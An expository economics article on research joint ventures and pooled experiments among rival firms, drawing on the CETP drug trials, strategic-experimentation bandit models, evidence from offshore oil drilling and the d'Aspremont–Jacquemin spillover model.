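# Research joint ventures and pooled experiments among rival firms

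## What rival firms pool, and why they would

A research joint venture is an agreement in which separate firms carry out or fund research together and share the results, while still competing in the market. Steel makers, chip makers and camera makers have formed them, some with public money. Economists study them because rivals working separately may each run the same trial, or put off one that they would all like to see run. Antitrust authorities watch them because firms that meet to discuss research can also discuss prices.

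By 2006 four drug companies were working on the same idea about heart disease. People with more HDL cholesterol in their blood have fewer heart attacks, and a drug that blocks a protein called CETP raises HDL. Only a very large trial could show whether raising it this way protects patients. Pfizer ran one with 15,000 people but gave up on 2 December 2006, after early data showed more deaths and more heart failure among those who took the drug (Honey 2007, *Drug designed to raise HDL levels falls down*). Lilly, Roche and Merck had their own CETP drugs and slowed development to watch for similar harm (Medical Xpress 2012). Roche gave up in 2012 and Lilly in 2015, both because the drug did not work, and Lilly's loss was put at as much as $90 million (Fortune 2015). Each company could hope to learn about as much from a rival's trial as from its own about whether blocking CETP protects the heart,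 yet each paid for its own. They could instead have run a pooled experiment, which is a trial of uncertain outcome whose cost and result several firms share.

### The terms, and some neighbours

A consortium is a research joint venture with many members, usually with its own staff, budget and rules on who owns the results. One example was the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in Austin, Texas. *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, a legal study by Wright (1986), reports that more than twenty companies, including Control Data, Kodak and Boeing, put in $600 million and hired 260 scientists. Most joint research is far smaller. Samuels (1987) found in *Research Collaboration in Japan* that about 90 per cent of joint research there was done through private agreements between two firms.

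Members can share their findings (result-sharing), choose their research spending together to maximise their combined profit (joint budget-setting), or do both. Economists call joint budget-setting an R&D cartel, which is a confusing name because the members still set their prices separately.

Some knowledge passes between firms with no agreement at all. The spillover, written β, is the part of one firm's research benefit that reaches other firms without payment, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, built it into a formula for a firm's cost of making one unit of its product:

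cost per unit = A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

Here A is the cost with no research, xᵢ is the firm's own research and xⱼ is its rival's. If β is 0.3, research that lowers a firm's own unit cost by a dollar lowers its rival's by 30 cents.

Research is precompetitive when members agree to share its results because they expect to compete only on what they build from it. The label therefore depends on the members' expectations, and they have to negotiate where sharing stops. Japanese camera makers found a workable boundary in the 1950s, when they pooled research on why lenses tarnish. According to *Technological Research Associations and University-Industry Cooperation*, the group first looked for one best method of prevention, but found that the members' manufacturing processes differed too much for a single method to suit them all. It then studied the causes jointly and advised each company on its own remedy.

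The evidence is against equating "precompetitive" research with basic research. Samuels cites a Japanese government survey in which basic research made up less than 14 per cent of collaboration between firms, while product development made up more than half. He also cites a 1972 study of British research associations, whose members cared least for joint projects that were either close to a product, where they competed, or so far from one that nobody could see a use. But product development was so common in the Japanese survey partly because four fifths of the joint research was between firms in different businesses, such as a ceramics maker and a car maker, which had little to fear from each other.

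Research joint ventures resemble mergers, licences and standards bodies, but differ from each. A merger combines whole firms and ends the competition between them, whereas members of a research joint venture combine only part of their operations and, as Wright notes, can keep their own laboratories running. A licence transfers existing knowledge for a price, while firms turn to joint research when the knowledge does not yet exist. A standards body settles which specification everyone will build to and need not discover anything, though joint research can also be used to set a standard. Samuels reports that when Hitachi and Fujitsu agreed in the 1980s to share the $100 million cost of developing a microprocessor, part of the purpose was to establish their own standard for the industry.

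A price cartel fixes prices or output and needs no research. The U.S. Congress' *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* distinguishes the two by defining joint research to exclude agreements on how members market their products and exchanges of price or sales data that the research does not require.

### Three reasons to pool

Rivals might pool research to share a fixed cost, to avoid doing the same work twice, or to prevent informational free-riding, in which a firm runs fewer trials, or waits, because a rival's trial will reveal the answer for free. These reasons often occur together, and companies seldom separate them in their announcements, but a small example can show the difference. Two rivals want the answer to one technical question, and a test that settles it costs 10.

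Suppose first that the answer is worth 7 to each firm and that each can keep its results secret. Neither will pay 10 for something worth 7, so there is no test. If they split the bill, each pays 5 and gains 2. The size of the cost was the only obstacle. Neither firm was going to duplicate the other's work, and neither was waiting for the other's result, which would have stayed secret. Control Data had this kind of gain in mind when it estimated that $14 million paid to MCC would give it access, over three years, to research costing about $119million. That figure should be discounted somewhat, because it comes from a founding member and counts what the research cost, which may be more than it was worth to Control Data. Sharing also reduces how much each firm stands to lose, though it doesn't change the chance that the project fails.

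If the answer is instead worth 15 to each firm and results are still secret, both firms test and each gains 5, but together they spend 20 on one answer. If they share a single test, each gains 10. Each firm would have tested alone, so the whole benefit comes from cancelling the second test. According to Samuels, Japanese planners gave this argument great weight because they worried about "excessive competition" and wanted to free scarce engineers for other projects. The usual objection is that two attempts at a problem are wasteful only if they would have produced the same result. Joint projects in Japan partly met this objection by asking two or more members to try different routes to the same goal.

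In the final case, the value is still 15, but the result becomes public as soon as the test is over, and each year of delay costs each firm 2. Either firm could afford the test, and neither would repeat one whose result it can read. A firm that tests now gains 5, while a firm that waits a year for its rival to test gains 13. If both wait for this reason, nobody runs the test that year. An agreement to split the cost gives each firm 10 straight away, but a firm that feels sure its rival will test alone next year will still decline to join, because it prefers 13 to 10.

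Survey evidence is consistent with firms avoiding uncertain trials, but it doesn't show which of the three problems is the cause. Wright cites one survey of industrial laboratories in which three quarters of projects had estimated odds of success of 80 per cent or better when they began, and only 3 per cent had odds below one half. A firm might choose projects with near-certain outcomes because they teach rivals little, or simply because it cannot bear a large loss.

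The example also assumes that an answer is worth as much to a firm when its rival has it too. Hitachi evidently thought otherwise. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited it to join Mitsubishi and Toshiba in a $60 million project on high-power lasers, but Hitachi judged itself well ahead and refused. The other two took the ministry's help, and Samuels writes that all three had comparable lasers by 1987.

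Wright lists one more motive, the "missing ingredient," in which one partner has a patent or skill that the other lacks. This explains many alliances between firms in different businesses, but it matters less among close rivals, who tend to have similar patents and skills.

### A product and a piece of news

Every trial gives its owner information about whether an approach works, but only a successful trial also yields a usable product.

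The distinction matters because the law protects products far better than news. A patent can stop a rival from selling the same compound, but not from reading that the compound failed and cancelling its own project. The firm that paid for the failed trial cannot charge the rival for that information. Its only protection is secrecy, and a trial with thousands of patients is hard to keep secret. Older discussions of free-riding mostly overlook this. Wright's free rider is an outsider who copies the venture's advances, for instance by taking a product apart, but a failed drug yields no product to take apart. The formula with β also leaves out this kind of free-riding, because it describes research that lowers production costs, while news of a failure saves rivals the cost of repeating it.

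Drug companies do react to such news. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, studied whether they continue a project after a competitor's fails. Rivals selling to the same patients should continue if the failure mainly leaves more room in the market, while rivals using the same technology should stop if it mainly teaches them about that technology's prospects. According to MIT Sloan's *How can companies learn from competitors' R&D failures?*, firms were more likely to abandon projects that used similar technology than projects aimed at similar markets.

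A change in US law provides another way to study the same behaviour. From 2007, drug companies had to publish detailed results of their clinical trials. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared projects for which the law changed the available information by different amounts. It found that companies then suspended more of their ongoing projects and started fewer new ones, mainly because they learned from other companies' failures. Companies must therefore have kept a good deal of useful information private before the change. It is harder to say whether the drop in new projects was a gain, because some of the projects that companies didn't start would have been dead ends, while others may have been trials they now preferred to let others run.

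Studies disagree about how much firms learn from a rival's failure. *The Value of Failures in Pharmaceutical R&D* used patent citations to measure who learns from whom. Patents from failed projects drew fewer citations than patents from successful ones, but more than patents with no clinical or preclinical information attached. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023), however, reports that of the early signals a company gets from its rivals, only a successful demonstration in patients really matters. Firms plausibly learn more from a rival's success because it proves that the approach can work, whereas outsiders often cannot tell whether a failure means that the approach is wrong or merely that the compound was a bad one.

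The CETP trials followed this pattern. BioCentury's *CETP strike two* recounts that after Pfizer stopped, other companies argued that the trouble lay in Pfizer's compound and that theirs bound to the protein differently. This looked like wishful thinking once Roche and Lilly had also failed. Then Merck's drug met its efficacy targets, which astonished analysts quoted by BioWorld. If the four companies had pooled their money in 2006 behind one trial of Pfizer's compound and taken the result as final, they would have saved a great deal of money but drawn the wrong conclusion about the approach. To benefit from pooling, they would have needed to share results across several compounds, which saves less.

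### From British associations to American consortia

Joint industrial research on a national scale began in Britain during the First World War. Government advisers proposed in 1916 that firms in the same industry should form research associations with state help, and the government published its scheme in 1917. According to The National Archives' *Department of Scientific and Industrial Research*, a "Million Fund" of £1 million paid for the early associations. Ministers expected the associations to support themselves eventually, but when the fund ran out in 1932 other public money replaced it, and by the end of the Second World War the government had dropped that expectation. About forty associations existed by the 1960s.

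Japan copied the British research associations after Masao Sugimoto, who directed a MITI engineering laboratory, studied them in the mid-1950s and recommended them for small companies that could not afford research. The first Japanese groups worked on car parts such as filters and radiators. Samuels notes that none of the 47 firms in the first four groups had its own research facility. A 1961 law gave the associations formal legal status, but only 13 appeared in the following decade, then 34 in the 1970s and 47 in the 1980s. By then large companies had joined, and their projects in microelectronics and biotechnology were meant to create new technology rather than spread existing knowledge, as the early groups had mostly done.

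American opinion was hostile for much longer. Samuels looked up "collaboration" in a standard industrial economics textbook of 1970 and found no entry, though "collusion" and its cross-references ran to 26 pages. Japanese export successes changed minds. In 1984 Congress told the courts to weigh the benefits of joint research against the harm to competition instead of condemning such research outright, and the chip makers' consortium SEMATECH followed later in the decade. The European Community set up the ESPRIT programme in information technology. Britain modelled its Alvey computing programme on a Japanese one, after Japan had earlier copied Britain's associations.

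New technology partnerships rose from 30 or 40 a year in the early 1970s to around 600 a year in the 1980s and 1990s, according to earlier work cited in *Vertical R&D Spillovers, Cooperation, Market Structure, and Innovation* (Atallah, 2000). That count includes alliances of every kind, not just those between rivals. In Belgian manufacturing, most cooperative agreements were with suppliers, customers or research institutes, and only a minority were with rivals.

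## Waiting for a rival's result: the theory and the evidence from oil wells

Two rivals may each put off a test in the hope that the other will pay for it, but once one of them runs it, the question is settled. Most research is less conclusive. A firm tries an approach, gets nothing, and has to decide whether to try again, while its rivals watch and grow more doubtful too. Economists study this as a "bandit" problem, named after the slot machine, in which a gambler chooses between a machine with a known payout and another that may be better or may be worthless. When several gamblers have identical machines and can watch one another play, each would prefer that the others risk their money on the uncertain machine.

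Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the bandit problem from one gambler to many. Good and bad news both arrive continuously in their model, which makes it hard to solve. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, simplified it so that a single success proves the risky option is the better one, and a little algebra then gives the points at which firms give up. One of their examples is a group of oil companies around an unexplored site, and the best evidence on the theory also comes from oil.

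### When a firm gives up

Each firm divides its effort between a safe option, which pays s a year, and a risky one. The risky option is either good for every firm or bad for every firm. If it is bad, it never pays anything. If it is good, it pays lump sums at random times, averaging g a year, which is more than s. A firm working full time on a good risky option receives lump sums at a rate of λ a year, so a λ of 0.1 means one every ten years on average.

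All the firms see what the others do and what they get, so they share one belief, p, about the chance that the option is good. The first success anywhere raises p to 1, and every firm then adopts the option. Until that happens, p keeps falling. Suppose that the firms have together put in X firm-years of work without a success. A good option would produce such a run of failures with probability e^(−λX), while a bad one would produce it for certain. Bayes' rule then gives

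odds that the option is good = starting odds × e^(−λX)

The fall in the odds depends only on the total work done. It makes no difference which firm did it or how quickly.

To find where a firm working alone gives up, compare what it loses by trying a little longer with what it might gain. Trying costs it s − gp a year, the safe income less what it expects from the risky option. In return it has a chance of λp a year of a success, which would raise its income from s to g permanently. At a discount rate of r, that increase is worth (g − s)/r. The firm gives up when the two sides are equal:

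s − gp = λp(g − s)/r

With μ standing for r/λ, which is high when firms are impatient or successes are slow to come, this becomes

p₁ = μs / [(μ + 1)(g − s) + μs]

The cut-off is lower than s/g, the belief at which the two options pay the same today, because a firm is willing to earn less for a while if it might learn something.

Now let N firms choose their effort together to maximise their joint income. A firm-year of trying costs the group exactly what it costs a lone firm, but a success raises the income of all N members. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore N times as large, and the group gives up at

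p_N = μs / [(μ + N)(g − s) + μs]

A larger group goes on to a lower belief, because more firms will use whatever it finds.

### Four rivals and a pool

Suppose s = 1, g = 2, μ = 1 and four firms start with a belief of 1/2. The formulas give a cut-off of 1/3 for a lone firm and 1/6 for the pool.

When the belief reaches 1/3, the odds have gone from 1:1 to 1:2. A firm that stops there misses a good option half the time, because half of good options would have produced no success by then. At 1/6 the odds are 1:5, so the pool misses a good option only one time in five. Getting that far takes about 2.3 times as much experimentation (ln 5 / ln 2). If both r and λ are 10 per cent a year, the lone firm gives up after 6.9 years. The pool's four firms put in 16.1 firm-years between them, which takes about four years.

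Separate firms do not follow the pool's rule because each counts only its own gain. At a belief of 1/4, trying costs a firm 0.5 a year and brings it an expected benefit of only 0.25, so no firm will pay for it alone. Yet it would also bring each of the other three firms 0.25, making the group's total benefit 1, twice the cost.

Separate firms choose their effort based on what they expect of one another. Keller and colleagues look for Markov equilibria, in which each firm bases its effort only on the current belief and none could do better by changing its plan. In the only such equilibrium where all firms behave alike, they stop trying at the lone firm's cut-off, however many firms there are. Three extra firms therefore add nothing to the total amount of experimentation.

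They also slow it down. With the example's numbers, the equilibrium formula implies that all four firms work full time only until the belief has fallen to about 0.48. By 0.4, each is putting less than 5 per cent of its effort into the risky option, and the four together are doing less than a fifth of what one isolated firm would do. They take about six years to get from 1/2 to 0.4, whereas the isolated firm takes four. Their effort then falls so fast that the belief approaches 1/3 but never reaches it. None of them is worse off than it would be alone, because each saves on its own trials, but they learn more slowly than if they could not see one another.

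Rivals can do better by taking turns, with one experimenting while the others keep to the safe option. The more evenly they share the experimenting, the faster they learn. But if they switch roles only a limited number of times, one firm must take the last turn. Since no other firm will continue its work, it is in the same position as a lone firm and stops at 1/3, so the total amount of experimentation is the same as before.

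This argument fails if no firm has a last turn. Keller and colleagues show that firms can alternate endlessly, each taking a shorter turn than the one before, until their belief is as close to the pool's cut-off as they like. A firm that skips its turn leaves the belief too high for the next firm to start, so it loses the benefit of that firm's work. Separate firms can therefore go past the lone firm's stopping point, but they do so slowly because only one of them works at a time below it. In the example, the belief would take about nine years to fall from 1/3 to nearly 1/6, whereas the pool would need a little over two. It is also hard to imagine companies doing this, since a well or a clinical trial can't be divided into ever smaller pieces.

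### When one success is not enough

If a firm's trial might persuade others to experiment, the firm has a reason to run it early, because it will then learn from their trials sooner. Bolton and Harris called this the encouragement effect and found that it partly offsets the temptation to free-ride by waiting.

The effect is missing from the simpler model because that model assumes a success proves the option is good, not because of how firms behave in practice. In that model, a firm can encourage its rivals only by having a success, and it then has nothing left to learn from them. Keller and Rady's *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) drops this assumption and treats a success as good news but not proof. In every Markov equilibrium of the 2010 model, some firm carries on past the point at which a lone firm would stop. The exact tie between separate firms and a lone firm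 is therefore a special result, while the finding that separate firms do less than a pool would is more general.

Firms also differ in skill. Das, Klein and Schmid (2019), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, gave two firms different technologies for exploring the risky option. Once again, all the Markov equilibria had the same amount of experimentation and differed only in how quickly the firms learned.

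### What the cure assumes

The pool carries on to 1/6 because its members can see each other's effort and every result, and they all gain when any of them succeeds. Real joint ventures often lack one or more of these conditions.

Suppose that members cannot see one another's effort. At a belief of 1/4, each member is supposed to give up 0.5 for a private gain of 0.25. A member that quietly does less can blame bad luck, because an idle laboratory and an unlucky one both produce nothing. Bonatti and Hörner (2011), in *Collaborating*, studied a team in this position and found that members both cut their effort and put it off, so that larger teams took longer to succeed. Better monitoring does not necessarily help. If colleagues can see that one member has slacked, the lack of success is weaker evidence against the project, so they stay more hopeful and work harder later, which rewards the slacker.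 Deadlines are more useful because they stop members from putting off the work. A pooling contract that only divides the bills and shares the results therefore still lets members free-ride on effort.

A firm that cannot see its rival's failures may repeat them, but it also has less reason to wait. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency*, modelled oil companies with private information about an area. They found that the companies tend to drill too little if they believe the area is poor and too much if they believe it is rich. Bargaining over the right to the information can correct the underinvestment but not the overinvestment, because each company has a reason to keep what it knows to itself. Members of a joint venture may also withhold information outright, which is a further problem.

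The bandit model assumes that when one firm makes the discovery, its rivals earn g from then on, just as it does. Among close competitors, this is the condition most likely to fail, because a rival's success often takes away customers. *The Impact of Market Structure and Learning* (Besanko and Wu, 2013) examines the choice between competing and cooperating when firms are also learning, and a little arithmetic shows why either can be better.

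Suppose an attempt costs 10 and has a one in four chance of success. If success is worth 30 to the firm that achieves it and 10 to each of three rivals, the firm's expected gain is 7.5, less than the cost, so it does not try. The four firms together expect to gain 15, so a pool would go ahead. Now suppose success is worth 60 to the winner but costs each rival 10 in lost business. The firm expects to gain 15 and tries, but the group's expected gain is only 7.5, so a pool would cancel the attempt. Pooling increases research in the first case and reduces it in the second.

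Racing can also lead to too many attempts at the same thing. Imagine two firms that are each certain to find an answer worth 30, but only the faster one can patent it. Each has an even chance of winning and expects 15, so both will pay 10 to enter. Together they spend 20 on a discovery that one of them could have made for 10.

All these sums leave out the effect on customers. A new product that takes sales from three older ones may greatly benefit its buyers, and a pool that cancels it because it hurts the members has not corrected a market failure. The argument for pooling as a remedy for free-riding is therefore strongest where a firm's result helps or at least informs its rivals without taking much of their business.

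Oil exploration comes close to this. A company that finds oil on its own tract does not normally take oil from its neighbours, and one well hardly affects the price. But the neighbours learn something from the find about the rock beneath their own tracts.

### Delay in the Gulf of Mexico

Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases off the coasts of Texas and Louisiana that the US government auctioned between 1954 and 1979. Each tract covered about five thousand acres in an area where nobody had drilled before, and different companies usually owned the tracts within an area. A company had five years to start exploring or it lost the lease. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the explored tracts ever produced oil or gas worth selling. A company could therefore gain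 by waiting for the result of a neighbour's well, if it could rely on the neighbour to drill.

Hendricks and Porter treat this as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side hopes to outlast the other. In their estimates for two neighbouring tracts, a typical tract was worth about $3.65 million to its owner after drilling costs. At an interest rate of 1 per cent a quarter, putting off the well for three months costs the owner about $36,500. If the neighbour drills in that time, the owner saves an average of $750,000, half the $1.5 million cost of a dry hole, because it can drop its own well if the neighbour finds nothing. Waiting therefore breaks even if there is about a 5 per cent chance that the neighbour will drill in the quarter. In equilibrium each owner drills with that probability each quarter, and about 15 per cent of the time neither has drilled when the last quarter begins.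 Both then drill at once, too late to learn anything from each other. A single owner of both tracts would never wait beyond the second quarter if drilling was worthwhile.

The drilling records show the predicted rush at the end. The share of remaining tracts that companies drilled each quarter fell for the first three years, rose slowly, and then jumped just before the leases ran out. In areas with more than twenty tracts, companies drilled 32 per cent of the tracts in the first year, then 23, 15, 17 and 30 per cent of those still unexplored in each of the next four years. Across the whole sample, companies never explored 24.3 per cent of the tracts, although they had paid an average of $2.86 million each for those leases.

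That last figure is not strong evidence of waste. Hendricks and Porter point out that their two-tract model also predicts that a quarter of tracts will go undrilled. A single owner who drilled one tract, found it dry and gave up on the other would also leave a quarter undrilled. The late rush is more informative. Differences in quality can explain why drilling slows after the first year, since companies drill their most promising tracts early, but they cannot explain why it speeds up again at the end. A change in the price of oil could explain that, but real prices hardly moved for most of the period.

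The way companies chose their wells also suggests that they were learning. In the first year, the size of an owner's winning bid was a good guide to whether it would drill. By the fifth year, the bid no longer helped predict this, and drilling elsewhere in the area was a better guide. However, companies responded less than one would expect to the number of neighbouring wells that had found oil, which weakens this evidence. Hendricks and Porter suggest that companies may have learned of finds late, or may not have made the best use of the information.

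The smallest areas show signs of cooperation. Drilling ended before the fifth year in about 65 per cent of areas with ten tracts or fewer. The areas where it ended early averaged about three tracts, while those where it continued into the fifth year averaged about five. Companies may find it easier to agree when there are few of them. But an owner with only two neighbouring tracts to watch also has less to wait for, and these figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

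Information from a neighbour's well encourages an oil company to wait, but if the two share a pool, the risk that the neighbour will drain it encourages the company to drill. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?*, set out to measure the combined effect of these incentives in the Gulf. If both are at work, a company that seems to ignore its neighbours may be responding to two incentives that roughly cancel. Weak evidence of delay is therefore a poor guide to how much information passes between firms.

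### Putting a price on waiting in the North Sea

The Gulf records show that companies waited, but not how much the waiting cost. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimated that cost for the British part of the North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government divided the sea into blocks of roughly 22 by 18 kilometres, awarded licences at its own discretion instead of by auction, and required little drilling in return. In the most sought-after areas in the 1970s, it typically required three wells for every seven blocks. The company that drilled a well could keep the data confidential for about five years.

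Hodgson first measured how much the result of one well indicates about wells nearby. The chances of success at two points had a correlation of 0.47 when the points were one block apart and almost zero when they were three blocks apart. Companies acted as if they knew this, drilling more nearby after a success and less after a failure. They responded to rivals' wells in the same direction, but only 20 to 50 per cent as strongly as to their own.

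Hodgson uses the gap between the two responses to estimate how often companies learned the results of rivals' wells before the data became public. If a company treats a well result the same way whoever paid for it, a weaker response to rivals' wells means that it often did not know the result. The estimate is that companies learned 64 per cent of rivals' results early, so the confidentiality rules evidently did not keep many results secret. Companies could trade data, and they shared contractors and investors. A successful well may also have looked different from the outside.

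Hodgson then built a model in which each company decides every month whether and where to drill, estimated the costs that best explained the companies' actual choices, and simulated the industry's history under different conditions. The table shows the results of four of these simulations. Surplus is the revenue of the companies and the government minus the cost of exploration and production, in billions of 2015 dollars.

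| Simulation by Hodgson | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus | Surplus discounted to 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 34 | 42.4 | 5.4 |
| Companies do not wait for rivals | 1,675 | 56 | 64.5 | 9.3 |
| Companies see all results but drill by their old rules | 1,574 | 39 | 52.3 | 7.0 |
| Companies see all results and maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 81.6 | 13.0 |

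In the second simulation, each company believes that no rival will drill again and that it will never learn the results still hidden from it. It therefore has no reason to wait. Companies drill only 8 per cent more exploration wells, but surplus rises by 52 per cent, mostly because they develop more blocks and develop them earlier. If all results are visible but companies keep their old drilling rules, surplus rises by about 23 per cent, because they waste fewer wells on ground that a rival already knows to be poor.

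Joint control has a far larger effect than either change. The companies drill 42 per cent more wells than under the actual rules, and discounted surplus more than doubles. The lone firm and the pool differ in the same way in the bandit model. A company that no longer waits for its rivals' results still stops when further drilling isn't worth it to that company, and only a group that counts the benefit to every member drills further.

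Companies that know in advance they will see all of their rivals' results have more reason to wait, which removes some or all of the gain from sharing. Hodgson's estimates of this effect conflict. In one simulation, full sharing lowers discounted surplus from 5.35 billion dollars to 4.72 billion once companies adjust. In another, the government publishes well data immediately and surplus rises to 6.85 billion. Both simulations are meant to describe companies that expect full disclosure, and the paper does not reconcile them. On this evidence, a rule that only forces firms to publish their results could help or hurt. Longer confidentiality might also help, since extending it from the actual five years to seven and a half raises surplus in the second set of simulations.

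The sizes of the other gains are uncertain too. Most of the extra surplus comes from development, but the model produces fewer developed blocks than the real industry did, which Hodgson attributes partly to the small number of developments in the data. The study is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The ranking in the table is easier to believe than the exact amounts, because it follows from the same reasoning as the bandit model and fits the direct evidence that companies drilled more where they held more of the surrounding blocks.

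That last finding suggests a remedy that needs no cooperation, namely giving each company blocks that are closer together, so that it keeps more of the benefit of each well. When Hodgson regrouped the licences this way, discounted surplus rose by 4 per cent. The gain is much smaller than under joint control, but the government could have achieved it by allocating the blocks differently.

### Why the neighbours did not pool

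If joint drilling was worth so much, oil companies should have been eager to arrange it, and they knew how to cooperate. *Essays on the Role of Information*, a Caltech thesis, calls institutions for sharing exploration information "quite common in the oil industry." Companies in the Gulf could legally bid together for tracts, although after 1975 the government barred any two of eight named firms from doing so. In the North Sea, Shell and Esso held equal shares in 97 per cent of the blocks that Shell operated.

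These arrangements mostly did not coordinate drilling between neighbours who could learn from each other's wells. Shell and Esso had a lasting alliance, but it covered only their own blocks and not those of neighbouring companies. Partnerships between the largest operators were otherwise rare. In the Gulf, owners of tracts above the same pool of oil often agreed to divide the revenue by a fixed rule, a practice called unitisation. This stops them from racing to drain the pool, but it does not cover neighbours who share only similar rock, and they have the most to learn from one another's wells. Only 383 of the 2,255 tracts in the sample were under unitisation agreements.

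The companies have to agree on a wider bargain before anyone drills, when they disagree about what their tracts are worth. Each has paid for seismic surveys and interprets them differently. A company that thinks its tract is the best in the area will want a larger share than its neighbours will grant. Hendricks and Porter add that joint bidding creates a free-rider problem, since a company that expects to have partners is tempted to let them pay for the surveys.

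Companies also had to think about the next sale. To plan wells together, they would have to show one another how they interpreted seismic data, and a company that was good at this would be helping its competitors bid against it. Hodgson gives a similar reason why companies in the North Sea did not sell one another their well results, which is that the data could help a rival win the next licence. The buyer also had no easy way of knowing what the data was worth before seeing it.

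Oil wells are in some ways an easy case for pooling. Neighbours can see a drilling rig from a distance, so no partner can pretend to have drilled, and one company's find rarely takes business from another. Even so, companies seem to have coordinated their exploration only in the smallest areas, if at all. They did not coordinate more because, to reach an agreement, they would have had to share information that they expected to need when they next competed.

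## Sharing results is different from setting budgets together

Unlike neighbouring oil companies, most firms lose sales when a rival finds a cheaper way to make its product, unless enough of the discovery leaks to them. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin modelled both effects to find out whether rivals do more or less research when they set their budgets together. In their model, joint budgets lead to more research only when β, the share of a firm's cost reduction that spills over to its rival, is above one half.

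### Two firms, two decisions

Two firms make identical products. They first decide how much research to do and then how much to produce. If they produce Q units between them, they can sell at

price = a − bQ

where a is the price at which nobody would buy and b is how fast the price falls as output rises. With c as the unit cost before any research, firm 1's unit cost is c − x₁ − βx₂ and firm 2's is c − x₂ − βx₁. A firm pays γx²/2 for research that lowers its own cost by x, which means that doubling the reduction takes four times the money.

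It is easiest to start with production and work backwards. Once the firms know their costs, each chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. In this kind of competition, a one-dollar fall in a firm's own cost raises its output by 2/3b, while a one-dollar fall in its rival's cost lowers its output by 1/3b. Firm 1's research lowers its own cost by x₁ and its rival's by βx₁, and firm 2's research works the same way in reverse. Firm 1 therefore produces

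q₁ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

and earns bq₁² before paying for its research.

With separate budgets, firm 1 adds research until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. An extra unit of x₁ costs γx₁ and raises the firm's earnings by (2/3)(2 − β)q₁, so it stops when

(2/3)(2 − β)q₁ = γx₁

Both firms are alike, so they do the same amount of research, x, and each produces [(a − c) + (1 + β)x]/3b. Substituting this for q₁ and solving for x gives

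research per firm, separate budgets = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

With joint budget-setting, the firms also count what x₁ does to firm 2, whose output changes by (2β − 1)/3b. The two effects add up to (2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β, which takes the place of 2 − β in the condition for stopping:

research per firm, joint budgets = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Joint budgets give more research when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means when β is above 1/2.

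### Why the threshold is one half

A firm's research hurts its rival by lowering the firm's costs, which lets it take sales from the rival, but helps the rival when the results leak and lower the rival's costs too. The rival's output depends twice as much on its own costs as on the firm's, so the two effects cancel out when the rival gets half of the firm's cost reduction.

A firm that sets its own budget ignores how its research affects its rival. If β is 0.2 and b is 1, for example, an extra unit of research raises the firm's own output by 0.6 units and lowers the rival's by 0.2. Two firms with a joint budget would also count the rival's loss and do less research. If β is 1, the same unit raises both firms' output by a third of a unit. The firm doing the research gains less than when β is 0.2, because its rival has all the same knowledge, so it cuts back. Two firms with a joint budget would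 count both gains and do more.

Joint budgets never reduce the members' profits, because the members could always agree on the amounts they would have chosen separately. When β is below one half, they gain by agreeing to do less research, so their customers pay higher prices. A competition authority therefore cannot assume that research will increase just because the firms want a joint budget.

### Four arrangements

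In these formulas, firms that set budgets together do not tell each other anything new, because β stays where it was. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, treated joint budgets and the sharing of results as separate choices, which makes four arrangements. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, expresses the difference in terms of the model: full result-sharing raises β to 1, while joint budget-setting changes whose profits a firm counts. (In this literature, "research joint venture" often means result-sharing with separate budgets, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

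Suppose a is 200, c is 100, b is 1 and γ is 2, and a fifth of the benefit of each firm's research leaks to its rival if the firms don't share results. Then 4.5bγ is 9, and with separate budgets each firm's research is 100 × 1.8/(9 − 1.8 × 1.2), or 26.3. Its unit cost falls by 31.6, which is 1.2 times its research, because it also receives a fifth of its rival's benefit. The table gives the same calculation for all four arrangements.

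| Arrangement | β | Research per firm | Cut in unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 0.2 | 26.3 | 31.6 | 112.3 | 1,231 |
| Joint budgets only | 0.2 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 120.6 | 1,323 |
| Result-sharing only | 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 114.3 | 1,633 |
| Both | 1 | 40.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 2,000 |

Joint budgets alone leave customers worse off, as the threshold implies. With the same leakage, the total benefit to firms and customers would be greatest at a research level of 46.9 per firm. The firms do less than that even under full competition, and joint budgets alone reduce their research further.

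When firms share results but set research budgets separately, each receives everything its rival finds. Yet costs fall slightly less than under full competition, because each firm cuts its own research nearly in half. Customers pay more, but each firm's profits rise by a third because it spends only 204 on research instead of 693.

Kamien and colleagues also found in their own model that when firms share results but set their own budgets, technology improves less and prices are higher than when they work independently. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) reports that if the firms also set budgets together, prices are lower and profits higher than under any of the other three arrangements. Firms that agree to share results without committing to spend can therefore all end up with less research to use.

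### The commitment to spend

Each member would like to break the best arrangement in the table. If firm 2 does the agreed 40 units of research, firm 1 can use all of firm 2's results and do only 17.5 units itself. Firm 1's profit then rises from 2,000 to 2,450, while firm 2's falls to 1,156. If both firms reason this way, they end up doing 14.3 units each, the same amount as under result-sharing alone. Neither has to hide any results to do this, so requiring members to disclose everything they find would not prevent it. They need a budget they can enforce, for instance by paying into a common fund before the research starts.

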